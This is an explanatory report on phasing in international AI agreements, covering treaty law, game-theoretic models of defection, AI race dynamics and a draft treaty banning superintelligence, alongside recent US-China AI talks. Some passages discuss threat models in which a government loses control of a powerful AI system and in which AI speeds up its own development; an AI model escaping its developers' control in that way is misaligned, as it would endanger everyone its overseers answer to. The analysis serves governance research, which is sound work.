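# Staged accession to international AI agreements and the risk from a single defector

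## What can a state join, and what counts as joining in part?

Governments have begun to make international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Some cover the supply of chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on, while others cover the safety of AI systems or the sharing of large computers. No single treaty covers the field, and states join agreements at different times. Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain coalition, grew from seven signatories at its start in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, began with 29 signatories in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

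Staged accession phases in an agreement's obligations, members or benefits over time instead of all at once. This is attractive because a government that would refuse the whole agreement may accept part of it. But some agreements only work if everyone keeps to them. In those cases, a state that accepts only part of the agreement, or accepts all of it and cheats, may cancel the benefit of the other members' concessions. A member that breaks its obligations, openly or in secret, is a defector.

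### What members exchange

Members of a compute-sharing agreement pool money or machines and get computing time in return. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI. For example, the European Union's EuroHPC undertaking buys supercomputers together with member countries.

In agreements on restraint, by contrast, nothing changes hands. Each state gives up something it could do, such as training a system above a certain size, in return for the same restraint from the others. Current examples are limited. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This commitment covers the use of AI but not yet its development. The Straits Times' *US and China should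 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that the two governments had agreed in September on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, so they too are adding commitments one at a time.

Members of an AI export-control agreement promise not to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. The controls are national laws, which several supplier countries adopt in matching form. Japan and the Netherlands did this for chip-making machines in 2023, after talks with Washington. Pax Silica looks similar but is not an export-control agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it had no licensing requirements as of March 2026.

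All three kinds of agreement control chips or their use. A compute-sharing scheme allocates time on them, a limit on training is in practice a limit on how many a developer can run and for how long, and an export control blocks their shipment abroad. Chips are also convenient to control. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large training run needs thousands of them, so the purchase is hard to hide in a budget. An inspector can count chips, which nobody can do with copies of a program. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

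A chip count also gives a rough ceiling on what a state can train. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days (8.6 × 10^6 seconds) would perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Real runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that, or about 3.5 × 10^25. The ceiling is loose because chips run faster with less precise arithmetic, better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a state can rent chips in another country.

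### Signing, ratifying and leaving

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since January 1980) sets out the general rules for joining a treaty. Signature usually comes first. If the treaty needs ratification, signing it shows that a state is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind that state to the treaty. Article 18 still requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

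Ratification is the act by which a signatory accepts a treaty as binding. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Some states call ratification "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal effect. Accession, in the strict sense, is how a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. It has the same legal effect as ratification, and is possible only if the treaty provides for it or the states concerned agree. In "staged accession", the word is used more loosely to mean any formal entry.

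Even after a state decides at home to join a treaty, its consent usually takes effect internationally only when it deposits a formal document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. This step can take a long time. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five deposits to enter into force. Two years later, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed it, but only the European Union had deposited its consent, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported. The World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by November 2026, but China had only just become the first of them to approve the founding agreement, according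 to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

No state has to perform a treaty's terms until the treaty enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, the default under the Vienna Convention is that every negotiating state must consent to be bound, so any one of them can delay entry into force. States can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally in the meantime. A state that joins after the treaty is in force is normally bound from the date of its own consent. The treaty does not lapse merely because withdrawals reduce its membership below the number required for entry into force.

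Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can consent to be bound by part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Drafters can write that permission into the treaty. They can also put the harder obligations into an optional protocol, a separate instrument that some of the parties ratify in addition to the main treaty. If neither option is available, a state can try a reservation, which is a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. A treaty may forbid all reservations, and even if it doesn't mention them, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

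If one state uses a reservation to exempt itself from a provision and a second state accepts this, the second gets the same exemption, but only in its dealings with the first. This works for obligations that run between pairs of states. For example, a government that keeps a partner's inspectors out of its data centres has little ground to object when the partner does the same. It works badly for a limit on training, because no state can stay under the limit towards some partners and exceed it towards others. The Vienna rules partly solve this problem by requiring every party to accept a reservation where the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each joined only on condition that all would apply the whole treaty. A strict limit among a handful of AI powers would probably fall under that rule.

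A state may lawfully withdraw from a treaty when the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a right to withdraw exists only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that gives notice and complies until the notice period ends has not defected, however much damage its departure does.

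### Treaties and declarations

Many AI agreements are political declarations rather than treaties. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the governments intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, is not, and US federal regulations (eCFR) cite it as an example of a text with only political or moral weight. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, is now drafting guidance on the matter. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition of a non-legally binding international agreement as one made in writing that does not in itself create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding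 International Agreements*).

Breaking a non-binding declaration is not a legal breach, because the declaration contains no legal obligations. The other signatories have no right that a court could enforce. They can drop their own promises in response, but they were always free to do so. There may still be political consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* describes the moral and political incentives to comply with non-binding instruments as potentially significant. An online encyclopedia entry, *Pax Silica*, describes that coalition's founding declaration as non-binding. If so, a signatory that ignored it would lose standing with the others but face no legal consequences.

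The understanding between Trump and Xi is harder to classify. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but an oral one can still be binding if the parties meant it to be. Accounts of the understanding also differ. Bessent spoke of barring autonomous AI from major military actions, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff. With no agreed text, neither government could easily show that the other had violated the understanding.

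### Four cases of incomplete adherence

Suppose a treaty requires its members to report their large data centres, keep every training run under a fixed limit, and sell advanced chips only to one another. Arvenia, an invented country with several large data centres, could fall short of full membership in four ways that are easy to confuse.

Arvenia could join for the reporting and the chip rule and openly decline the training limit, which is open partial adherence. If the treaty allows this, Arvenia does nothing unlawful, and the other members know exactly which obligations it has accepted. They can decide beforehand whether the treaty is worth having on those terms. But they should examine this combination carefully, because Arvenia would be buying chips as a member while training systems that no other member may train.

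Arvenia could instead denounce the treaty in public and quietly promise one member that it will stay under the limit. Under this kind of secret adherence, Arvenia restrains itself, but the remaining members still see a rival with no limit and may build accordingly. The promise is also fragile, because Arvenia could drop a secret promise without public embarrassment. Article 102 of the UN Charter also requires member states to register their treaties, and according to the United Nations guide, a government cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ.

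Arvenia could instead ratify everything, report four data centres, and secretly train above the limit in a fifth. It would then be a defector, a member secretly in breach. The law clearly favours the other parties. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and violating a provision essential to its purpose is a material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The other parties may then suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself without the others' agreement. But they can use these rights only once someone finds the fifth data centre. Until then, they keep to the limit, rely on false reports, and fall behind without knowing it.

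Finally, Arvenia could refuse to sign and openly train whatever it likes. It would then be an outsider. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them, so Arvenia would not be in breach. If it signed but did not ratify, it would be between a member and an outsider, not bound by the treaty's limits but obliged not to defeat its purpose.

Three of these cases can have the same physical result, an Arvenian AI system above the limit, but they need different remedies. Better inspection might expose the hidden data centre, but it would not help with an outsider that isn't hiding anything. An offer of shared computing time might persuade an outsider to join, but it would reward a member that was cheating. For open partial adherence, the remedy is mostly to draft the agreement so that it specifies which obligations a state may leave out and what it may still receive while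 it does.

People disagree about whether letting states join in stages, with this kind of open partial entry, builds an agreement or leaves a gap that one of them can use. A year of reporting might make the training limit easier for Arvenia to accept, because by then inspectors would know the buildings and Arvenian officials would have seen that the others report honestly too. But Arvenia might also see no reason to take the last step, because it would already have the chips.

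## When does one defector undo an agreement?

The harm Arvenia does by stopping short, or by cheating, depends on how the members' efforts combine. One missing contribution lowers the total only a little if each state's restraint adds a little to a common total, but it can make all the other contributions worthless if the result depends on whichever state does least.

### How efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for how individual contributions determine how much of the good people get. Under the ordinary rule, they get the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, they get only the smallest contribution. For example, if each household on a low-lying island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in over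 the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everyone.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems in much the same way in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) summarises. Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort, so the world can do it without Monaco or Montenegro, but eradicating polio takes every country.

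When the sum rule has a threshold, contributions still add up, but most of the benefit arrives only when the total passes a critical level. For example, a fish stock can survive heavy fishing as long as enough fish remain to breed, but it collapses below that number. One cheating fleet therefore matters much more when the stock is close to that number than when it is well above it.

Agreements to share computing are the least exposed to a defector. The operator of a supercomputer can close a user's account, so time on it isn't really a public good. If Arvenia stops paying, it loses access, and the other members have to do without its money. The exception is a scheme whose machines are in Arvenia.

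With export controls, the damage depends on how much the defector can supply. If a buyer under embargo wants 100,000 advanced chips, a member that can divert 2,000 meets only 2 per cent of the demand, but a member that makes an irreplaceable part can undo the whole embargo. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the first two are South Korean. South Korea's departure would therefore matter far more than that of a country that only buys chips. The motive to defect is profit, and it grows as other members comply, because a buyer with fewer sellers will pay more.

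A ban on a dangerous AI system comes closest to the weakest-link rule. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argues that one reckless project outside an agreement could undo the restraint of every member. The team is concerned with superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which it expects to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The weakest-link rule applies only if that expectation is right. If the banned systems would instead cause more cyberattacks or fraud, the harm would grow with the number of systems, and a ban with one defector would still be worth having.

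A defector might not need much hardware to break such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the same institute, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s, running at a realistic 40 per cent of their peak speed, would reach that limit in 29 days. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, they would cost about $31 million. An embargo that stopped 99 per cent of 100,000 chips would still leave the buyer with enough to break the ban. That run would not necessarily be dangerous. The drafters set the limit low on purpose, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

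### Free riding among ten states

No world government enforces treaties, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying in to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled this problem and concluded that such agreements can achieve little. In a simple linear version with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself.

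A state that restrained itself alone would lose 5 and gain 2, so none does. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. All ten would like that outcome, but each would do better still if the other nine restrained themselves and it did not.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, sets out the usual test in three stages. States first decide whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose whatever is best for themselves. The treaty is self-enforcing if, once all this has happened, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The ten states give these results:

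| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

Only the coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would each gain 4 from restraint and lose 5, so they abandon it too and the leaver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. No outsider wants to join, because a fourth member would get 3 and an outsider gets 6. In every larger coalition, a member gains 3 by leaving, because its own restraint takes 5 from it and gives it back only 2, and the others continue without it.

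If the other nine states threaten to stop when one leaves, the threat isn't believable, because they get 13 each if they carry on and nothing if they stop. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) makes the general point that a punishment deters only if it hurts the offender and the states imposing it are better off going through with it. As the number of cooperating states grows, they lose more by withdrawing cooperation and the threat becomes less credible, so two countries can manage a shared lake much more easily than a large group could.

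The number is also small in the standard version of the model, where self-enforcing agreements have at most three signatories. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports this limit and finds that stable coalitions may be significantly larger when countries trade fuel and goods. In this model, however, wide membership is a sign that states had little to gain from cooperating. Suppose that each state's restraint brings every state a benefit of only 0.6 instead of 2. Nine states will now hold together, because if one left, the other eight could not cover their costs. But each member gains just 0.4, and even full cooperation would give each state only 1.

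The model also assumes that everyone sees a member leave. In the coalition of three, a member that secretly stopped restraining itself would get 4 from the other two members' restraint without giving anything up, compared with the 1 it gets by complying. So even this coalition is stable only if its members can detect a breach.

States that deal with each other repeatedly can do better than this if each restrains itself only as long as the others do. They can also penalise outsiders. Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions on non-signatories can change the decision to join, because each state then prefers to join if enough others have. Sanctions on non-signatories alone don't remove the temptation to join and then do too little.

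### Fear and confidence under a ban

Changing one assumption removes the opportunity to free-ride. Restraint still costs each of the ten states 5, but each receives 20 if all ten comply and nothing otherwise. Full compliance again leaves each state with 15. A state that breaks the ban saves 5 but loses 20, so it ends up with 0, because its own breach destroys the benefit.

The ban can still fail. A state that complies while another cheats gives up 5 and gets nothing in return. Since 5 is a quarter of 20, complying is worthwhile only if the state believes there is more than a one in four chance that all nine others will comply. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 86 per cent likely to comply for the combined chance to reach one in four. With thirty members, each has to be about 95 per cent likely to comply. A government could therefore break the ban because it fears another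 state will cheat, even if it wants everyone to comply.

A government could also break the ban because it thinks it can win. Suppose it believes that it would gain 60 by building the forbidden system if it kept control, and lose 40 if it didn't. If an intact ban is worth 15 to it, the gamble looks worthwhile once it puts its chance of success above 55 per cent. Fear of a rival lowers this threshold. If the government thinks there is an even chance that a rival is already building the system, and values losing to that rival at −20, complying is worth −2.5 on average. The threshold then falls to 37.5 per cent, assuming the rival's project doesn't change the government's own chance of success.

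These payoffs are invented, but they show how two governments with identical interests could act differently because one trusts its engineers more. They also show why overconfidence and free riding need different remedies. A government that fears cheating needs evidence that the others comply, whereas an overconfident one needs evidence that the system is dangerous to its owner. Making the ban more valuable to everyone helps somewhat in both cases, but it does not correct a false belief.

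Research on simpler weakest-link problems is fairly encouraging. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and argued that this helps explain unselfish behaviour in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction of milder underprovision. But people who defect in such a game gain only the contribution they save, while a government that thinks it can build and control a superintelligence expects to gain much more by defecting.

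Smallpox eradication is the great success among weakest-link problems. It cost about $100 million more than continued control would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, according to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. The campaign still nearly failed, because some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without outside money and help. An AI ban could have the same weakness if a government intended to comply but could not supervise its own companies. In that case, technical assistance would do more good than sanctions.

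Barrett also warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link problem, because solving the problem requires every state to take part and states are free to stay out of a treaty. The World Health Organization's constitution partly addresses this by binding every member to its health regulations unless that member explicitly rejects them.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

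Cooperation is much easier when the danger threshold is known. Barrett's 2013 paper draws on an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which each group had six players with €40 each. If a group paid in less than €120 in total, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. The players could not communicate, and half of the ten groups failed to reach the target.

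Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If all six sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one refuses, the other five do best by paying €84 between them and leaving the last €36 to the refuser. The refuser will pay, because paying leaves it €4 for certain, and not paying gives it a one in ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth the same on average. It ends with €4 instead of €20, so it has no reason to refuse. This works only if the five can commit to stopping at €84 and relying on the refuser to prevent the catastrophe. It is doubtful that governments would do that with human survival at stake.

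Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of not knowing how much a group must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 tokens for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every token bought gave each member €0.05. Before buying, the students announced non-binding pledges. If the group bought fewer than 150 tokens, each member lost €15 or, in some groups, an amount between €10 and €20 that nobody knew beforehand.

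When the line was fixed at 150, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew its size. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer tokens than they had pledged. Other groups knew only that the line could fall anywhere between 100 and 200, and they bought fewer than 80 tokens on average. Sixteen of these twenty groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Most students in these groups bought less than they had pledged, whereas almost everyone who knew the line kept their pledge. Free riding returned when the line was uncertain because no one could tell whether their own tokens would make the difference.

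An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later article that reviews these experiments. That is some comfort for AI negotiators because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Their legal limit of 10^24 FLOP gives inspectors something definite to enforce, but a government could reasonably believe that a run at twice the limit would do no harm. The experiments are also an inexact comparison because the danger in them depended on the group's total, while under an AI ban the largest single run matters most.

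### A race between developers

If a ban fails, or never existed, developers compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that competition. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

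A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such gain is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs ε × 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as teams or enmity increase. With µ = 2, meaning that capability can vary by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions, and with maximum enmity, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

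| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the top right figure from 60 to 20 per cent. More teams usually make disaster more likely, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

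Less intuitively, the risk in the model is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is just ahead of its nearest rival cuts safety to stay there. This complicates AI agreements, since an inspector who counts chips to check compliance also reveals how capable a country is. But the model does not cover what happens when states learn that their rivals are complying, which removes a reason to race. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can obstruct the trust that agreements need.

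The model simplifies racing by assuming that safety only slows a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. Armstrong and colleagues list other refinements they left out, such as fuzzy information, unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The model also doesn't let teams decline to race, so it is best read as describing the race that members fall back into when an agreement collapses. The number of teams then depends on how many members kept the ability to compete.

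### How long can one state pause?

A leading country that stops alone gives up its lead over whoever comes next. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and leads can change quickly. Scher and colleagues also say it's unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so catching up with the leader might not bring a developer close to the danger.

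If the estimates are about right, the pause lasts as long as the members' lead over the most advanced developer outside the agreement, so a new member lengthens it directly only if that member was the nearest follower. China's entry would add perhaps a year and a half. Twenty countries without large data centres would add nothing to the lead by joining, though they could deny an outsider chips or a place to move its researchers.

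The MIRI team thinks a coalition could do better than wait for the next developer to arrive. If its members controlled chip production, outsiders would get few new chips, and their existing ones would wear out and become obsolete. Outsiders could still improve their algorithms until they needed fewer chips, but the team expects this to take a state with little compute many years. On this view, a ban needs only the countries that could build the system or supply the means, so the weakest-link problem applies to far fewer than the world's nearly 200 states.

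### Two treaties that lost a state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The MIRI team recounts that North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and that most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on it. The treaty remained in force after North Korea left, and the team still thinks an AI agreement should aim for at least the same level of adherence.

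The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works more like a collection of regional bargains than a pure weakest-link treaty, and North Korea's defection mainly damaged the bargain in its own region. A pure weakest-link treaty would not have survived, because once one state had the bomb, the others' restraint would have had no value. But Argentina still benefits when Brazil stays non-nuclear, whatever North Korea does. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, also had American promises of protection.

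The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases lost a much bigger participant when the United States declined to ratify it. Australia also stayed out at first, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation, according to Barrett's 2006 chapter. The other parties went ahead and the agreement entered into force, as the sum rule predicts. The remaining members still gained something from their own cuts, so they had no reason to stop. But Barrett judged that without the largest emitter of the time, the treaty would do little to reduce greenhouse gas concentrations.

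In both cases the remaining members' restraint kept some of its value. An AI ban would probably survive a defector that had few chips and no realistic way to get more, since the others would be about as safe as before. If the defector were near the frontier, the MIRI team expects that members with their own computing hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race unless they were certain that someone could stop it. A country threatened by a neighbour's nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's for protection, and deterrence may keep both arsenals unused. But if the danger comes from losing control of the AI system itself, an ally's system offers no such protection, and building a second one adds another chance of disaster.

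## How can obligations be phased in, and how many states must join first?

Governments can phase in an agreement in four ways. They can all join at the start and take on heavier obligations later. A few can accept the full obligations at once and bring in other countries afterwards. They can sign a general treaty and then add protocols with specific limits. Or they can agree now on duties that begin only if a specified event occurs, such as tests showing that an AI system is dangerous. With any of these methods, they also have to decide how many states must ratify the agreement before it binds any of them.

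### Adding obligations over time

Scher and colleagues drafted a ban on superintelligence, with an appendix describing how the United States and China could reach it in six stages. They call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but it shows what each stage could contain.

The American and Chinese leaders begin with a joint declaration. They promise to keep AI out of certain uses, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both governments start to track AI chips, declare a small part of what they find, and fund research on how to check what chips are used for.

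In the second stage, the two governments open secure lines between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centres are. It does not share the algorithms or the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Each government also gives notice before a training run or a release above an agreed size. Other countries can begin to report their large data centres in the same format.

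In the third stage, the two governments mostly negotiate a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, rules for moving chips into monitored buildings, and limits on research. They also test their methods for checking chip use before relying on them. The ban starts in the fourth stage. In the fifth, countries use the time this gives them to study how to build superintelligence safely, including how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment). In the sixth, they apply what they have learned. Scher and colleagues therefore treat the ban as temporary, though it could last for decades.

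In the first three stages, the two countries mostly exchange information. They accept the limit on training only in the fourth, when the whole ban takes effect at once. This order suits a weakest-link problem, where a partial ban gives little protection if one state can still build the dangerous system. Partial information is still useful, because a government that knows where most of its rival's data centres are can concentrate on looking for the rest.

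The drawback is that the two countries keep racing while they talk. The appendix gives no dates, and arms control has sometimes moved slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but agreed to inspect each other's missile bases only in 1987. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and AI may start to speed up its own development. Their November 2025 draft cites median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for when AI will automate AI research. If each of the first three stages took two years, the ban would start in late 2031, and AI might already have automated AI research by then.

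### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have carried out parts of the first two stages, though not in order. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel resembles the secure line in the second stage. But the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. In mid-November, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

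Even a working channel between the US and Chinese governments is useful only if they have information to share. No US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to the Delo commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The White House's accord with leading developers commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill. An American official could therefore call Beijing without knowing what had happened in an American laboratory. This gap is easier to close than most because each government can pass its own reporting law without waiting for the other.

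The two sides may also start to compare how they test AI. About a week before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would fall short of the second stage's annual disclosures, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing what the tests found.

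The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is closest to the opening declaration in the MIRI sequence. It extends the two countries' 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, but how far is unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first describes an agreement on "any military decisions" that AI makes, then one on launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target during a minor skirmish would break the broader version but not the narrower one. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

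Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

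Nothing suggests that the two governments are close to the third stage. In September, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival. VOA reported that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The lead makes the second stage difficult too, because annual disclosures would show the trailing country what is possible and roughly how much hardware it takes, while the leading country would learn mainly how far ahead it was.

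### A general treaty first, limits later

The ozone treaties are the best-known success of the framework method. In 1985, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and then cut it by half over about a decade. In 1990 they agreed to phase these chemicals out by 2000. A government that was unsure about the science in 1985 could join the convention without committing to the cuts.

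States normally have to ratify each new instrument separately, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol avoids some of these ratifications by letting a large enough majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers if the parties cannot reach consensus. The new limits also bind the parties that voted against them.

An AI agreement would need something similar. As algorithms improve, a FLOP limit that was strict at signing could be loose by ratification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for updating such limits. One treaty proposal has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the limit, and other researchers want a review as often as every couple of months. Parliaments could not ratify a new protocol as often as these proposals call for reviews.

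The MIRI draft gives the job to a technical body, whose decisions an Executive Council can veto. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and can amend the main text by consensus. This is quick, but any other country that joins has to accept in advance whatever those two later decide, which some governments will find hard to explain to their own citizens.

A framework can also stall. The United States ratified the 1992 UN climate convention, which set no binding targets for cutting emissions, but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set them. It still kept its seat at the climate negotiations. Because a framework is easy to join, it brings in states that would refuse a limit later, so the number of parties is a poor guide to how many will accept one.

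### Duties that wait for a trigger

A conditional agreement lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same text. A government that thinks superintelligence is fifty years away sees itself as giving up very little by promising to stop when tests show that the danger is near. A more worried government gets a promise that it expects to need soon.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a developer whose project exceeds a fixed amount of compute would come under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and its corporate governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems, would oversee these audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. An inspector can calculate whether a project exceeds the compute threshold,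 but the decision to pause depends on judgement.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set different compute thresholds for regulation, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach the lowest threshold in 42 minutes and the highest in about 290 days. The lowest would bring many university projects under oversight, while the highest would miss some powerful models.

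The evidence for a pause would come largely from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and are still crude. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a system might cause harm. Britain's AI institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

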